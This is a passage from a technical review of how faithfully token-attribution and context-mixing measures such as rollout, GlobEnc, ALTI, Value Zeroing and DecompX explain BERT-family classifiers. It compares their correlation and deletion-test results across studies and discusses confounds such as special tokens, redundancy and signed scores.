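The top row is Abnar and Zuidema's rollout. In the second row, Modarressi and colleagues kept the attention weights but replaced rollout's fixed half with GlobEnc's estimate of how much each token mixes with others. That change alone raises the SST-2 figure by 0.43. Replacing the attention weights with the norms of the contribution vectors, while keeping the fixed half, raises it by 0.72. Both changes together bring it to 0.73.

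GlobEnc adds only a little to this on BERT-base, between 0.03 and 0.06. Its distinctive step is to count both layer normalizations (counting only the first lowers the SST-2 correlation to −0.21). Most of the improvement over rollout therefore comes from the value vectors and the true size of the residual connection, which Kobayashi and colleagues had already included in their norm-based scores.

Chaining the layers with rollout also helps, but it helps much only when the measure includes the residual. On SST-2, GlobEnc's matrix for the last layer alone has a correlation of 0.41 with gradient×input, and rollout raises this to 0.77. For norms that leave out the residual, rollout raises the correlation only from 0.40 to 0.44. This makes sense because the residual connection determines how much of a word's information stays at its own position, where later layers can use it. If the chain omits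 the residual, it shows most of that information moving to other positions within a few layers.

The ordering held up in two other models. GlobEnc reached 0.83, 0.77 and 0.76 for the three tasks on BERT-large, and 0.64, 0.68 and 0.47 on ELECTRA, an encoder that learns by spotting replaced words. It was the highest of the eight measures in every case, although the 0.47, on HateXplain, leaves a good deal of disagreement. Rollout with the fixed half got −0.25, −0.48 and −0.21 on BERT-large, and −0.37, −0.24 and 0.01 on ELECTRA. GlobEnc's lead on MNLI over norms with the measured residual was also larger in these models, at 0.11 and 0.14.

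All these replications use the same reference score, but the rest of the setup can also change the correlation substantially. Rollout with the fixed half got 0.13 on SST-2 in Abnar and Zuidema's 2020 study and −0.24 in Modarressi and colleagues' study. Modarressi and colleagues name two differences: the earlier study used DistilBERT instead of BERT, and it summed the gradients without multiplying them by the embedding. The earlier study also used 100 sentences instead of the whole validation set. (Modarressi and colleagues quote the earlier figure as 0.14, which is the result for attention flow.) Together these differences moved the correlation by 0.37, which is more than the 0.29 that norms gain on SST-2 from including the measured residual. Correlations from different papers therefore can't be ranked against each other.

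### Value Zeroing and the blank-out test

In 2023, Mohebbi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing using the blank-out score as their reference. The model had to fill a masked position with the form that agrees in number with another word in the sentence, for example "were" rather than "is". The researchers correlated the blank-out scores with each measure's scores for that position, using both pre-trained BERT and BERT fine-tuned on the task. They combined the context-mixing scores across layers by rollout. The gradient-based scores didn't need this step, because a gradient with respect to the input embeddings already passes through every layer.

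| Score | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, with residual | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Norms, with residual and first normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gradient×input | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

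Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one and multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a neutral input and passes the differences back to the tokens. In the fine-tuned model, both come closer to blank-out than gradient×input does, as one would expect, since they account for a large change in the input rather than a tiny one. In the pre-trained model, integrated gradients does slightly worse than gradient×input.

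Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that Value Zeroing explains the model's behaviour more faithfully than the other methods. It has the highest figure in both columns, and it clearly leads the other context-mixing measures in the fine-tuned model, where ALTI is next at 0.19. Its lead over DeepLIFT is 0.06 before fine-tuning and 0.02 after, and 0.02 is weak evidence for preferring one method to another.

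Is 0.31 a poor result, though? It looks like one beside 0.77, but the task keeps the numbers down. If a single cue word determines the answer, removing any other word may change the probability by almost nothing, and the order of those tiny changes is close to noise. Spearman's correlation gives the order of the unimportant words the same weight as everything else. Take a sentence of $n$ tokens and a measure that always ranks the cue word first, as blank-out does, but whose order for the remaining tokens is unrelated to blank-out's. Its expected correlation is

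$$\rho = \frac{n(n-1)/4}{n(n^2-1)/12} = \frac{3}{n+1} .$$

The numerator is the expected sum of products of the two sets of centred ranks, and the denominator is the largest value that this sum can take. For ten tokens the result is 0.27. An average of about 0.3 over short sentences could therefore come from a measure that finds the cue word every time, or from one that often misses it but ranks the other tokens roughly in order. Counting how often the top-scored token is also the top blank-out token would distinguish these cases.

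The task doesn't always impose this limit. Abnar and Zuidema's small network also had to find one subject noun, and rollout reached 0.71 on it, so the effects of the less important words must have had a consistent order.

### Why GlobEnc does well on one reference and badly on the other

Modarressi and colleagues used gradient×input as their reference score, but it correlates only 0.11 and 0.16 with blank-out. A measure that copied its ranking exactly would get the same low correlations in the blank-out test. On number agreement in BERT, the two reference scores are nearly unrelated, so no measure could have correlated strongly with both.

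But GlobEnc does even worse than gradient×input, so the choice of reference can't be the whole explanation. Comparing the five measures that appear in both studies shows where the results differ.

| Measure | Gradient×input, SST-2 | Blank-out, pre-trained | Blank-out, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, with residual | 0.73 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
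| Norms, with residual and first normalization | −0.21 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.09 |

Attention weights correlate poorly in both kinds of test, and so do measures that count only the first normalization. Including the residual connection raises the correlation of norm-based scores with gradient×input by 0.29 but lowers their correlation with blank-out by 0.16 and 0.19. GlobEnc, which includes the residual, shows the same pattern. ALTI also includes it but does not show the pattern, which suggests that the problem comes from combining a large residual with a score based on vector length, rather than from the residual itself. This is a guess, because ALTI also differs from GlobEnc in its distance function and its handling of the second normalization.

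One of three other differences between the studies is which token's row the researchers read. For GlobEnc, they read the row for CLS, whose last-layer vector had been fine-tuned to carry the answer. For Value Zeroing, they read the row for the masked position, and Mohebbi and colleagues note that CLS was not used during their fine-tuning. Each measure applies the same formula to every row, but it could still describe one kind of position better than another.

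The model's training also differed between the two studies. One used a classifier with a new head, while the other had BERT fill in a blank, as it does in pre-training. Fine-tuning lowered GlobEnc's correlation from −0.01 to −0.09 and raised Value Zeroing's, which is evidence against the explanation that GlobEnc needs a model that has learned the task.

The task itself probably matters more. The vector at a masked position has to encode that a verb belongs there, that it is a form of "to be", what tense fits, and whether it is singular or plural. Words that supply the first three kinds of information contribute to that vector, so a context-mixing measure counts them. But the blank-out score leaves them out because they raise the logits of "were" and "is" together. In a sentiment classifier, by contrast, fine-tuning has shaped the CLS vector around the same distinction that the reference score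 concerns. The masked-verb task would therefore lower the correlations for all the context-mixing measures in the 2023 test, including Value Zeroing, which helps explain why the correlations are low throughout the table but not why GlobEnc's is the lowest.

GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing scores have no sign, which also lowers their correlation with blank-out. Removing a noun of the wrong number may make the right answer more probable, in which case blank-out ranks that noun last, while these three measures can rank it high.

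Modarressi and colleagues reported the reverse mismatch in the DecompX paper. Value Zeroing did poorly in their tests, which masked many words at once in models fine-tuned on SST-2 and MNLI, though they acknowledged that the different tasks might have contributed. Correlating every measure with both gradient×input and blank-out, using one fine-tuned classifier and one set of sentences, would separate the effect of the task from that of the reference. Abnar and Zuidema did this for attention in their small model, and rollout and attention flow correlated better than last-layer attention with both references. The GlobEnc study used only the gradient reference, the Value Zeroing study used only blank-out, and the two share no task. Their results therefore can't show how much of GlobEnc's fall from 0.77 to −0.01 is due to the reference rather than to other differences.

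### Special tokens and embedding length

The treatment of special tokens, such as CLS and the separator, is one of two technical details that could have raised the high correlations without the measure being any better. BERT's attention weights often concentrate on these tokens, and a reference score may rank them at the very top or bottom.

Suppose a sentence has ten words and two special tokens, and a measure and its reference rank the words in unrelated ways, so their correlation over the words alone is 0. If both rank the two special tokens highest, in the same order, the correlation over all twelve tokens is about 0.42. If one ranks them highest and the other ranks them lowest, in reverse order, it is about −0.42. With 25 words and two special tokens, the correlations are 0.21 and −0.21.

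Modarressi and colleagues don't say whether they dropped special tokens when they tested GlobEnc, but their results imply that they kept CLS. In the first layer, adding the residual to the norms changes only CLS's own entry in the CLS row, so if they had left CLS out of the ranking, norms with and without the residual would have had the same correlation with gradient×input. Instead, the correlations are −0.48 and −0.50. The difference is tiny, presumably because CLS ranked near the top either way, but the other tokens could not have caused it. Abnar and Zuidema's first-layer results imply that they kept CLS too.

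How much this matters depends on where gradient×input ranks the special tokens, which the published averages do not show. In the case most favourable to GlobEnc, both rankings put both special tokens on top. An overall correlation of 0.77 would then correspond to about 0.71 among the words alone in a sentence of 25 words, and about 0.60 in a sentence of ten. So special tokens could have raised GlobEnc's score somewhat, but they can't have produced most of it. They may have had a larger effect on the score for attention weights, at the other end of the table. If attention favours the separator while gradient×input ranks it low, the correlation can turn negative even though the words are in a reasonable order. Part of the gap between −0.24 and 0.77 may therefore come from two tokens that carry no meaning. Reporting the correlations with and without those tokens would show how much.

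Second, both scores depend on the embedding $e_j$. Gradient×input multiplies the gradient by it, and the first layer's contribution vectors are computed from it. If the gradient and the attention weights stay fixed, doubling the embedding's length doubles the reference score and, apart from biases, the contribution. This shared factor can make the two scores correlate even if nothing else connects them.

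To see how large this effect could be, write the measure as $\lVert e_j \rVert\, a_j$ and the reference as $\lVert e_j \rVert\, b_j$, where $a_j$ and $b_j$ are unrelated to each other and to the length. If the logarithms of $a_j$ and $b_j$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, and the logarithm of the length has variance $\lambda^2$, then the correlation between the logarithms of the two scores is

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda^2 + \sigma^2} .$$

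If the length varies as much as the other factors, two otherwise unrelated scores correlate at 0.5. If its standard deviation is a third of theirs, the correlation is only 0.1.

BERT is likely to be nearer the second case. Before the first layer, the model normalizes each embedding so that its entries have mean zero and the same standard deviation for every token, which gives all embeddings the same length. The lengths then differ only because the model applies learned factors and constants, which are the same for every token. If one instead multiplies the gradient by the word embedding from before normalization, that embedding's length may vary more, but normalization largely removes this variation from the vector on which the context-mixing measure is based. Either way, the two scores share little variation in length.

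The ablation supports this. Norms with the residual and only the first normalization contain the embedding, as GlobEnc does, but correlate −0.21 with gradient×input on SST-2, so sharing the embedding is evidently not enough to produce a high correlation. It could still contribute, because both scores take a Euclidean norm, which gives extra weight to the few dimensions with very large values. The GlobEnc results do not include a direct control for this, such as correlating gradient×input with embedding length alone or with the size of the embedding in those few dimensions.

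### When two words do the same job

Modarressi and colleagues attributed most of the conflict between their results and those of Mohebbi and colleagues to the blank-out score, which removes one token at a time and so misses the joint effect of tokens. In their example, "The movie was great and amusing", the sentence is still positive without "great" because of "amusing", and still positive without "amusing" because of "great". Both words may therefore get low blank-out scores, although they are the reason the sentence is positive.

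A two-word model makes the point exact. Let $a$ and $b$ be the evidence from "great" and "amusing", with $a = b = 1$, and let the output be $f = \min(1, a+b)$. Then:

| Input | Output | Change from the full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 1 | – |
| Without "great" | 1 | 0 |
| Without "amusing" | 1 | 0 |
| Without either | 0 | 1 |

Removing either word alone doesn't change the output, but removing both eliminates it. Blank-out therefore gives both words zero, the same as "the". DecompX's common slope is one half here, so it gives each word 0.5. The Shapley value also gives each word 0.5. Evaluating measures by their correlation with blank-out would penalize this sensible division.

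The objection is correct but limited, and it also applies to gradient×input. Like blank-out, gradient×input gives both words a score of zero, because the output has levelled off. Replacing blank-out with gradients would not help with this kind of redundancy.

How much this matters depends on where the output levels off. Suppose each word raises the logit of "positive" relative to "negative" by 4, and the two logits are equal without them. The probability of "positive" is 0.9997 with both words, 0.982 with one and 0.5 with neither, so removing one word lowers it by about 0.018 and removing both lowers it by 0.50. The blank-out scores badly understate the two words' joint effect, but both words still rank above one whose removal changes nothing, and Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks. Redundancy that comes from the final softmax therefore has little effect on a rank correlation within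 a sentence. Redundancy inside the network, before the logits, can give the two words the same score as "the" or, with a little noise, a lower one.

The objection is also weaker for the sentences that Mohebbi and colleagues used. They chose number agreement because, in their account, the cue word is the only information in the context that determines the right answer. In one example, whose subject is "pictures", blanking out that word lowers the probability of the right verb by 0.99, so nothing else in the sentence made up for its loss. The gradient-based scores tended to highlight "hat" instead, a singular noun that could mislead the model. With a single cue, blank-out has little redundancy to miss, so the objection doesn't excuse GlobEnc's result on this task. The objection is much stronger for film reviews, where several words often indicate the same sentiment.

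A blank-out score of zero can correctly show that the model didn't need "great" given the rest of the sentence, but it doesn't measure how much of the output came from that word.

The critics have a stronger case, however, where redundancy is common. Value Zeroing also silences one token at a time, so, like the blank-out score, it would miss a word's importance when another word carries the same information. Some of its correlation with that score would come from this shared error. Measures that split a sum, such as GlobEnc and DecompX, would score lower because they credit both words. This bias is probably small on agreement sentences, but a blank-out test on sentiment data would favour Value Zeroing over measures that split a sum.

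Removing words in groups detects the redundancy in "great and amusing", but the experimenter must choose which groups to remove. A ten-word sentence has 45 pairs of words and 1,023 non-empty groups, and each removal needs another run of the model. The usual shortcut is to pick the groups using the measure's scores, removing the highest-scored words first.

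## What happens to predictions when the highest-scored tokens are deleted?

In the earlier example, "The movie was great and amusing", a model that needs only one of the two positive words keeps its prediction until both are deleted. When words are deleted from the highest score to the lowest, the prediction collapses at the second deletion if the measure ranks "great" and "amusing" first, and at the third if it ranks "movie" between them. A deletion curve can therefore show the importance of redundant words that a blank-out score misses, provided the measure ranks them close together.

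Most of the published results for context-mixing measures come from two studies of encoders, the 2022 ALTI paper and the 2023 DecompX paper. In both, the newly proposed measure outperformed the others, usually by a wide margin.

### Turning the curve into a number

Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text $x$. Let $r_{:k}$ be the $k$ per cent of tokens with the highest scores, and $x \setminus r_{:k}$ the text without them. For a set $B$ of deletion rates, Ferrando and colleagues define

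$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k \in B} \big( f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{:k}) \big), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k \in B} \big( f(x) - f(r_{:k}) \big) .$$

Comprehensiveness is high when the model needed the top tokens. Sufficiency is low when those tokens alone are enough to keep the prediction, so lower is better. Both use the predicted class rather than the correct one, so they also work for texts the model gets wrong, as Jacovi and Goldberg required.

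The ALTI study used deletion rates of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. Suppose the probability falls by 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.55 at these rates. Comprehensiveness is the sum of the falls, 1.00, divided by six, or 0.167. Deleting nothing can't change the prediction, so only four of the rates can contribute and the score cannot exceed 4/6, or 0.67. The average fall over those four rates is 0.25, which is 1.5 times the comprehensiveness score. Published scores can be converted to this average in the same way.

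Sufficiency has an odd term at 0 per cent, where the formula keeps no tokens. With two equally common classes, the predicted class has an average probability of about 0.5 when the input is empty, so this term alone should add about 0.08 to every score. ALTI's sufficiency on Yelp is 0.022, so the actual calculation evidently treated the 0 per cent term differently. The term wouldn't affect the ranking, because it is the same for every measure.

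Modarressi and colleagues use AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. It averages over the $N$ texts at one masking rate $K$:

$$\text{AOPC}(K) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( p(\hat{y} \mid x_i) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_i^{(K)}) \big) ,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $\tilde{x}_i^{(K)}$ is the text with $K$ per cent of its tokens masked. Averaging this over the rates gives nearly the same quantity as comprehensiveness, apart from the divisor. In the example above it would be 0.25 instead of 0.167.

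The ALTI study removes tokens, while the DecompX study replaces them with BERT's mask token so that the damaged text looks more like the fill-in-the-blank sentences from pre-training. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that deletion results depend on this choice and that comparisons require tokens to be perturbed in the same way. We therefore can't compare scores across the two studies, but we can compare how each study ranks the measures.

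### ALTI against gradients and older measures

Ferrando and colleagues tested the encoders BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and DistilBERT on four datasets. For SST-2, the longer film reviews of IMDB, and Yelp's business reviews, the model classifies the sentiment of a text. The fourth dataset consists of Wikipedia sentences with the verb masked, and the model predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. They took the token scores from the CLS row for the sentiment tasks and from the masked position's row for the verb task.

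The table shows comprehensiveness scores. "Norms" is the length of the contribution vector, computed with the residual connection and the first normalization included, then combined across layers by rollout. The two gradient methods take the L2 norm over the embedding's entries.

| Model and data | ALTI | Integrated gradients | Gradient×input | GlobEnc | Norms | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
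| BERT, SST-2 | 0.317 | 0.223 | 0.199 | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.074 |
| BERT, Yelp | 0.255 | 0.111 | 0.081 | 0.118 | 0.082 | 0.076 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.308 | 0.214 | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.148 | 0.090 |
| BERT, agreement | 0.372 | 0.315 | 0.279 | 0.251 | 0.273 | 0.108 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.269 | 0.223 | 0.187 | 0.161 | 0.168 | 0.076 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 0.138 | 0.087 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.266 | 0.200 | 0.183 | 0.154 | 0.133 | 0.077 |
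| RoBERTa, agreement | 0.390 | 0.363 | 0.280 | 0.305 | 0.275 | 0.223 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.332 | 0.295 | 0.235 | 0.240 | 0.157 | 0.152 |
| DistilBERT, Yelp | 0.237 | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.124 | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.304 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.252 | 0.175 | 0.183 |
| DistilBERT, agreement | 0.382 | 0.372 | 0.333 | 0.341 | 0.315 | 0.241 |

In all twelve cases, the probability falls most when the deleted tokens are the ones ALTI scores highest. For BERT on SST-2, the average drop over the four non-zero deletion rates is 0.48 for ALTI, 0.33 for integrated gradients and 0.11 for rollout. ALTI also has the best sufficiency in eleven of the twelve cases. In the other, BERT on Yelp, it ties with a version of integrated gradients that averages over the embedding's entries instead of taking their norm.

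The size of ALTI's lead depends on the text. On Yelp with BERT, ALTI scores more than twice as high as any other measure, but on agreement sentences with DistilBERT it leads integrated gradients by only 0.01. Ferrando and colleagues expected the small gap, since most methods can find the important words in a short, simple sentence. Also, once a sentence's only cue word is deleted, deleting more words has little further effect on the prediction.

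Small gaps in this table are weak evidence that one measure is better than another. The same paper reports ALTI's comprehensiveness for BERT on Yelp as 0.255 in its main results and 0.221 in a comparison of distance functions. ALTI ranks first with either figure, but the difference of 0.034 is larger than many of the gaps between the other measures.

Most of ALTI's advantage comes from scoring each contribution vector by its distance from the layer's output rather than by its length. Ferrando and colleagues tested this change alone, keeping the contribution vectors, the rollout step and the Euclidean norm the same. Comprehensiveness rose for every model and dataset. For BERT, it rose from 0.134 to 0.300 on SST-2, from 0.148 to 0.286 on IMDB and from 0.273 to 0.374 on agreement sentences. Switching to the Manhattan distance, which ALTI uses, then added only 0.017 for BERT on SST-2 and slightly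 lowered its agreement score. The switch helped RoBERTa more, adding as much as 0.063 on IMDB.

These measures cover the same components, so the difference supports the argument that the conversion from vector to score matters as much as coverage. So does the finding by Ferrando and colleagues that adding the second normalization to ALTI hardly changed the deletion curves of ten BERT models with different random seeds.

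Adding that normalization to length-based scores raised their correlation with gradient×input on SST-2 from −0.21 to 0.77. In the deletion test on SST-2, norms without it score 0.134 and GlobEnc, which includes it, scores 0.174. On BERT's agreement sentences, the norms do better than GlobEnc. A large difference in correlation can therefore accompany a small difference in deletion score. Special tokens may explain part of this, because a change in their rank affects the correlation but not a test that deletes only words.

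### DecompX and masking

Modarressi and colleagues tested fine-tuned BERT models on SST-2, MNLI, HateXplain and QNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They masked the highest-scored tokens and averaged AOPC over all masking rates.

| Measure | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
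| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| Gradient×input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |

They also masked the lowest-scored tokens first. This resembles sufficiency, because the top tokens stay in place, and here a lower AOPC is better.

| Measure | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
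| DecompX | −0.001 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| ALTI | 0.040 | 0.191 | 0.121 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.062 | 0.203 | 0.127 | 0.156 |
| Gradient×input | 0.088 | 0.164 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| GlobEnc | 0.111 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.204 |

DecompX performs best in all eight comparisons. When only the 10 per cent of tokens it scores highest are left unmasked, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 drops by 2.6 percentage points from 92.9 per cent. The drop is 7.3 points with the best of the other context-mixing measures and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

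In another test, Modarressi and colleagues trained a new BERT on only the top-scored tokens of each text, 20 per cent of them for single sentences and 40 per cent for pairs. On SST-2, the new model reached 92.2 per cent when DecompX selected the tokens, 88.3 with ALTI, 72.4 with GlobEnc and 67.2 with gradient×input. This shows that the selected tokens carry enough information to predict the label. It is weaker evidence that the original model used them, because a different model made these predictions.

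### The advantage of a signed score

DecompX's scores have a sign and refer to one class, while ALTI, GlobEnc and the L2 versions of the gradient methods are never negative. The sign matters in a deletion test. Suppose three tokens contribute 3, −2 and 1 to the logit of the predicted class, for a total of 2. Deleting the two tokens with the highest signed scores removes the 3 and the 1, which leaves −2. With an unsigned measure, even one whose magnitudes are exactly right, the same test removes the 3 and the −2, which leaves 1. The unsigned measure scores worse because it ranks a token that lowers the logit above one that raises it.

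DecompX's results on SST-2 show signs of this effect. A model that had lost all evidence would be right about half the time on this two-class task, but average accuracy is 40.8 per cent when the tokens DecompX scores highest are masked. The remaining words in many of these sentences must therefore favour the wrong class. This would be expected if the masking removes words that support the prediction and leaves those that oppose it. The AOPC of −0.001 for the lowest-scored tokens is also consistent with this, since masking words that oppose the prediction raises its probability. For comparison, accuracy under ALTI's masking is 57.7 per cent.

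Whether this advantage is fair depends on the purpose of the test. The sign matters for explaining a prediction because it shows which way each word pushed. But it describes an effect on the output, so it can't show whether DecompX tracks the mixing of tokens inside the model better than ALTI does. Without the classification head, DecompX scores below all four of the other measures on SST-2. Ranking DecompX's tokens by absolute value would separate the effect of the sign from how well DecompX tracks mixing. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) takes absolute values this way when it applies the ALTI paper's two metrics to other attribution methods, with masking and a fixed rate of 20 per cent.

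Modarressi and colleagues also left signed gradient×input out of the comparison and used only the L2 form. The signed form is the most informative baseline for DecompX because the two are closely linked algebraically.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies include ALTI, integrated gradients, gradient×input and GlobEnc, and for BERT on SST-2 both rank them in that order, from best to worst. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the studies used different deletion methods and came from different groups, one of which had designed GlobEnc and still ranked it last.

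The order changes on other datasets, where ALTI beats both gradient methods on SST-2 and HateXplain but loses to both on MNLI and QNLI. MNLI and QNLI use pairs of sentences, while ALTI's own paper tested only single texts, so its win in every comparison there may have depended on the choice of tasks. One possible reason for the losses is that ALTI doesn't distinguish between classes. In an MNLI example from Modarressi and colleagues, the model predicts entailment, but the older measures highlight the words "or bolted", which mattered for the contradiction class. This explanation fits MNLI, which has three classes, better than QNLI, which has two.

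How the measures rank can also depend on whether one masks the highest-scored or the lowest-scored tokens first. On MNLI, integrated gradients ranks second, behind DecompX, when the highest-scored tokens are masked first, but fourth when the lowest-scored are. ALTI rises from fourth to third. A measure can therefore identify the few most influential words and still be wrong about which words can be removed with little effect.

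GlobEnc scores close to gradient×input, the method its designers validated it against, as expected from the strong correlation between the two rankings. Across the twelve cases in the ALTI study, the two differ by at most 0.037 in comprehensiveness, and each is ahead in six. In the DecompX study, gradient×input is ahead on all four tasks, by 0.003 to 0.046. On SST-2, ALTI and DecompX find tokens whose deletion changes the prediction more, but a correlation with gradient×input can't detect this improvement, because any departure from the gradient ranking would lower it.

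### Value Zeroing on RoBERTa

The DecompX paper reports Value Zeroing's poor result in an appendix, where Modarressi and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa-base classifiers for SST-2 and MNLI. They published deletion curves but no table of averages. They acknowledge in a footnote that the difference in setup may have contributed to the result, since Mohebbi and colleagues had used models that fill in a blank in agreement sentences.

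Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024), in *NormXLogit*, report the same failure for BERT on SST-2. They suggest two causes: Value Zeroing's use of rollout, and its zeroing of one token at a time, which misses redundant words. Rollout can't fully explain the failure, because ALTI also uses it and does well on SST-2. If redundancy is the cause, Value Zeroing should do better on sentences where only one word signals the sentiment.

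A deletion test on those agreement sentences would check this prediction. The existing results cover only sentiment and entailment, and both come from groups that include Mohammad Taher Pilehvar, a co-author of DecompX. They are good evidence against using Value Zeroing with rollout to explain a sentiment classifier, but they don't test Value Zeroing's single-layer scores.

### Results from other groups

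ALTI and DecompX each won a test run by their own designers. That doesn't necessarily mean the designers did anything wrong, but they chose the tasks, the deletion method and the competing measures. For DecompX, Modarressi and colleagues left out methods that perturb the input, citing earlier reports that these were inefficient and unreliable.

Abbasi and colleagues reran DecompX on BERT to compare it with their own method, NormXLogit. NormXLogit builds on a simple score called LogAt, which applies the classification head to each token's last-layer vector and takes the logit of the predicted class. NormXLogit multiplies LogAt by the length of the token's input embedding. They also included a random order of tokens, which the two earlier studies lacked.

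| Method, BERT | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.460 |
| NormXLogit | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.402 |
| LogAt | 0.364 | 0.566 | 0.394 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.364 |
| Gradient×input | 0.339 | 0.456 | 0.364 |
| Random order | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.273 |

DecompX beats integrated gradients by 0.207, 0.119 and 0.096, compared with margins of 0.287, 0.124 and 0.072 in the original study. Its lead over gradients therefore replicates, although the replication is only partly independent because Pilehvar worked on both studies. The replication is more credible because the result went against the method that Abbasi and colleagues were proposing.

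On MNLI, masking tokens at random lowers the probability by 0.361 on average, which is over 60 per cent of DecompX's score. An AOPC of 0.5 on that task would therefore be only 0.139 above the random baseline.

On MNLI, LogAt scores within 0.02 of DecompX even though it doesn't trace how tokens mix. It also scores well ahead of the gradient methods, which Abbasi and colleagues had again reduced to unsigned norms. A signed, class-specific score seems to be enough for most of the advantage over the gradient methods on this task. It isn't enough on SST-2, where DecompX leads LogAt by 0.21. DecompX lost to NormXLogit on STS-B, where the model predicts a similarity rating instead of a class, but Abbasi and colleagues ran DecompX there without a classification head and used the length of its vectors.

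Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) provide a more independent test in *Normalized AOPC*, because they were studying the metric and had no attribution method of their own to promote. They first show that the best possible score depends on the model. For example, two linear models each receive four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1, and each input's correct contribution is its weight. Deleting the inputs one by one, from the largest contribution to the smallest, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. A perfect explanation therefore scores lower on the first model only because that model spreads its weight more evenly.

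Real models differ even more. Among short Yelp reviews, the highest AOPC that any order of tokens could reach was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. Edin and colleagues therefore search for the best and worst orders and rescale:

$$\text{normalized AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}} .$$

Trying every deletion order is feasible for up to about twelve words. For longer texts, a search keeps only the most promising orders at each step. The correction often changed which model looked easiest to explain, but it mostly preserved the ranking of methods within a model. This problem therefore probably doesn't affect the rankings in the ALTI and DecompX papers. It can affect comparisons between rows of their tables, so ALTI's scores of 0.317 on BERT and 0.269 on RoBERTa don't show that it is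 more faithful to BERT.

In Edin and colleagues' comparison of eight attribution methods, DecompX was the best on longer Yelp reviews. Its normalized comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB, three quarters of the way from the worst deletion order to the best, but only 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. On SNLI, another entailment dataset, integrated gradients and LIME seemed to do better than DecompX. LIME masks many random combinations of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Edin and colleagues used the same mask token for LIME as for the test, so LIME was fitted to the same kind of input that the test used. Even so, the SNLI result means that DecompX, which won every comparison in its own paper, doesn't win on every task or against every method. The comparison didn't include ALTI, GlobEnc or Value Zeroing.

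Independent 2025 and 2026 reruns of the full comparison are hard to find. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) uses AOPC to compare a new measure with many baselines, but the only context-mixing measures among them are raw attention and rollout, the weakest in the older tests. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) examines ALTI-Logit, a successor to ALTI that divides up a logit, so its results are for a different formula.

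In the closest recent comparison of two of the older measures, *FrugalPrompt*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) took the unusual approach of using GlobEnc and DecompX to shorten prompts. They scored the tokens with a BERT model, kept the top 80, 60 or 50 per cent in their original order, and gave the result to a separate language model. With half the tokens, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 classified 92.1 per cent of texts correctly using GlobEnc's selection and 86.8 per cent using DecompX's, compared with 94.9 per cent for the full text. GlobEnc also did better on question answering, at 71.6 per cent against 67.0. DecompX did better on reasoning problems, with 26.5 per cent solved against 14.6, but the model solved 78.6 per cent with the full prompts.

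The classification result reverses the order from the DecompX paper without contradicting it, because the scores describe BERT but Llama made the predictions. A selection can help Llama without being faithful to BERT, or the reverse. Raiyan and colleagues also assume that a token's score, multiplied by a constant for the task, is an upper limit on the harm from removing that token alone, and they cite tests from the GlobEnc and DecompX papers as support. Those tests compared rankings with gradients or masked tokens in groups, so they don't establish such a limit. A redundant word can have a high score even though removing it does no harm, and the prediction can depend on a word with a low score.

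## Can the effect of deletion be trusted as a reference?

A deletion curve tests a measure properly only if the prediction changes because information is missing. But when a classifier trained on complete sentences is given a review with half its words deleted, its prediction may change because the input is unlike its training data rather than because of which words were deleted.

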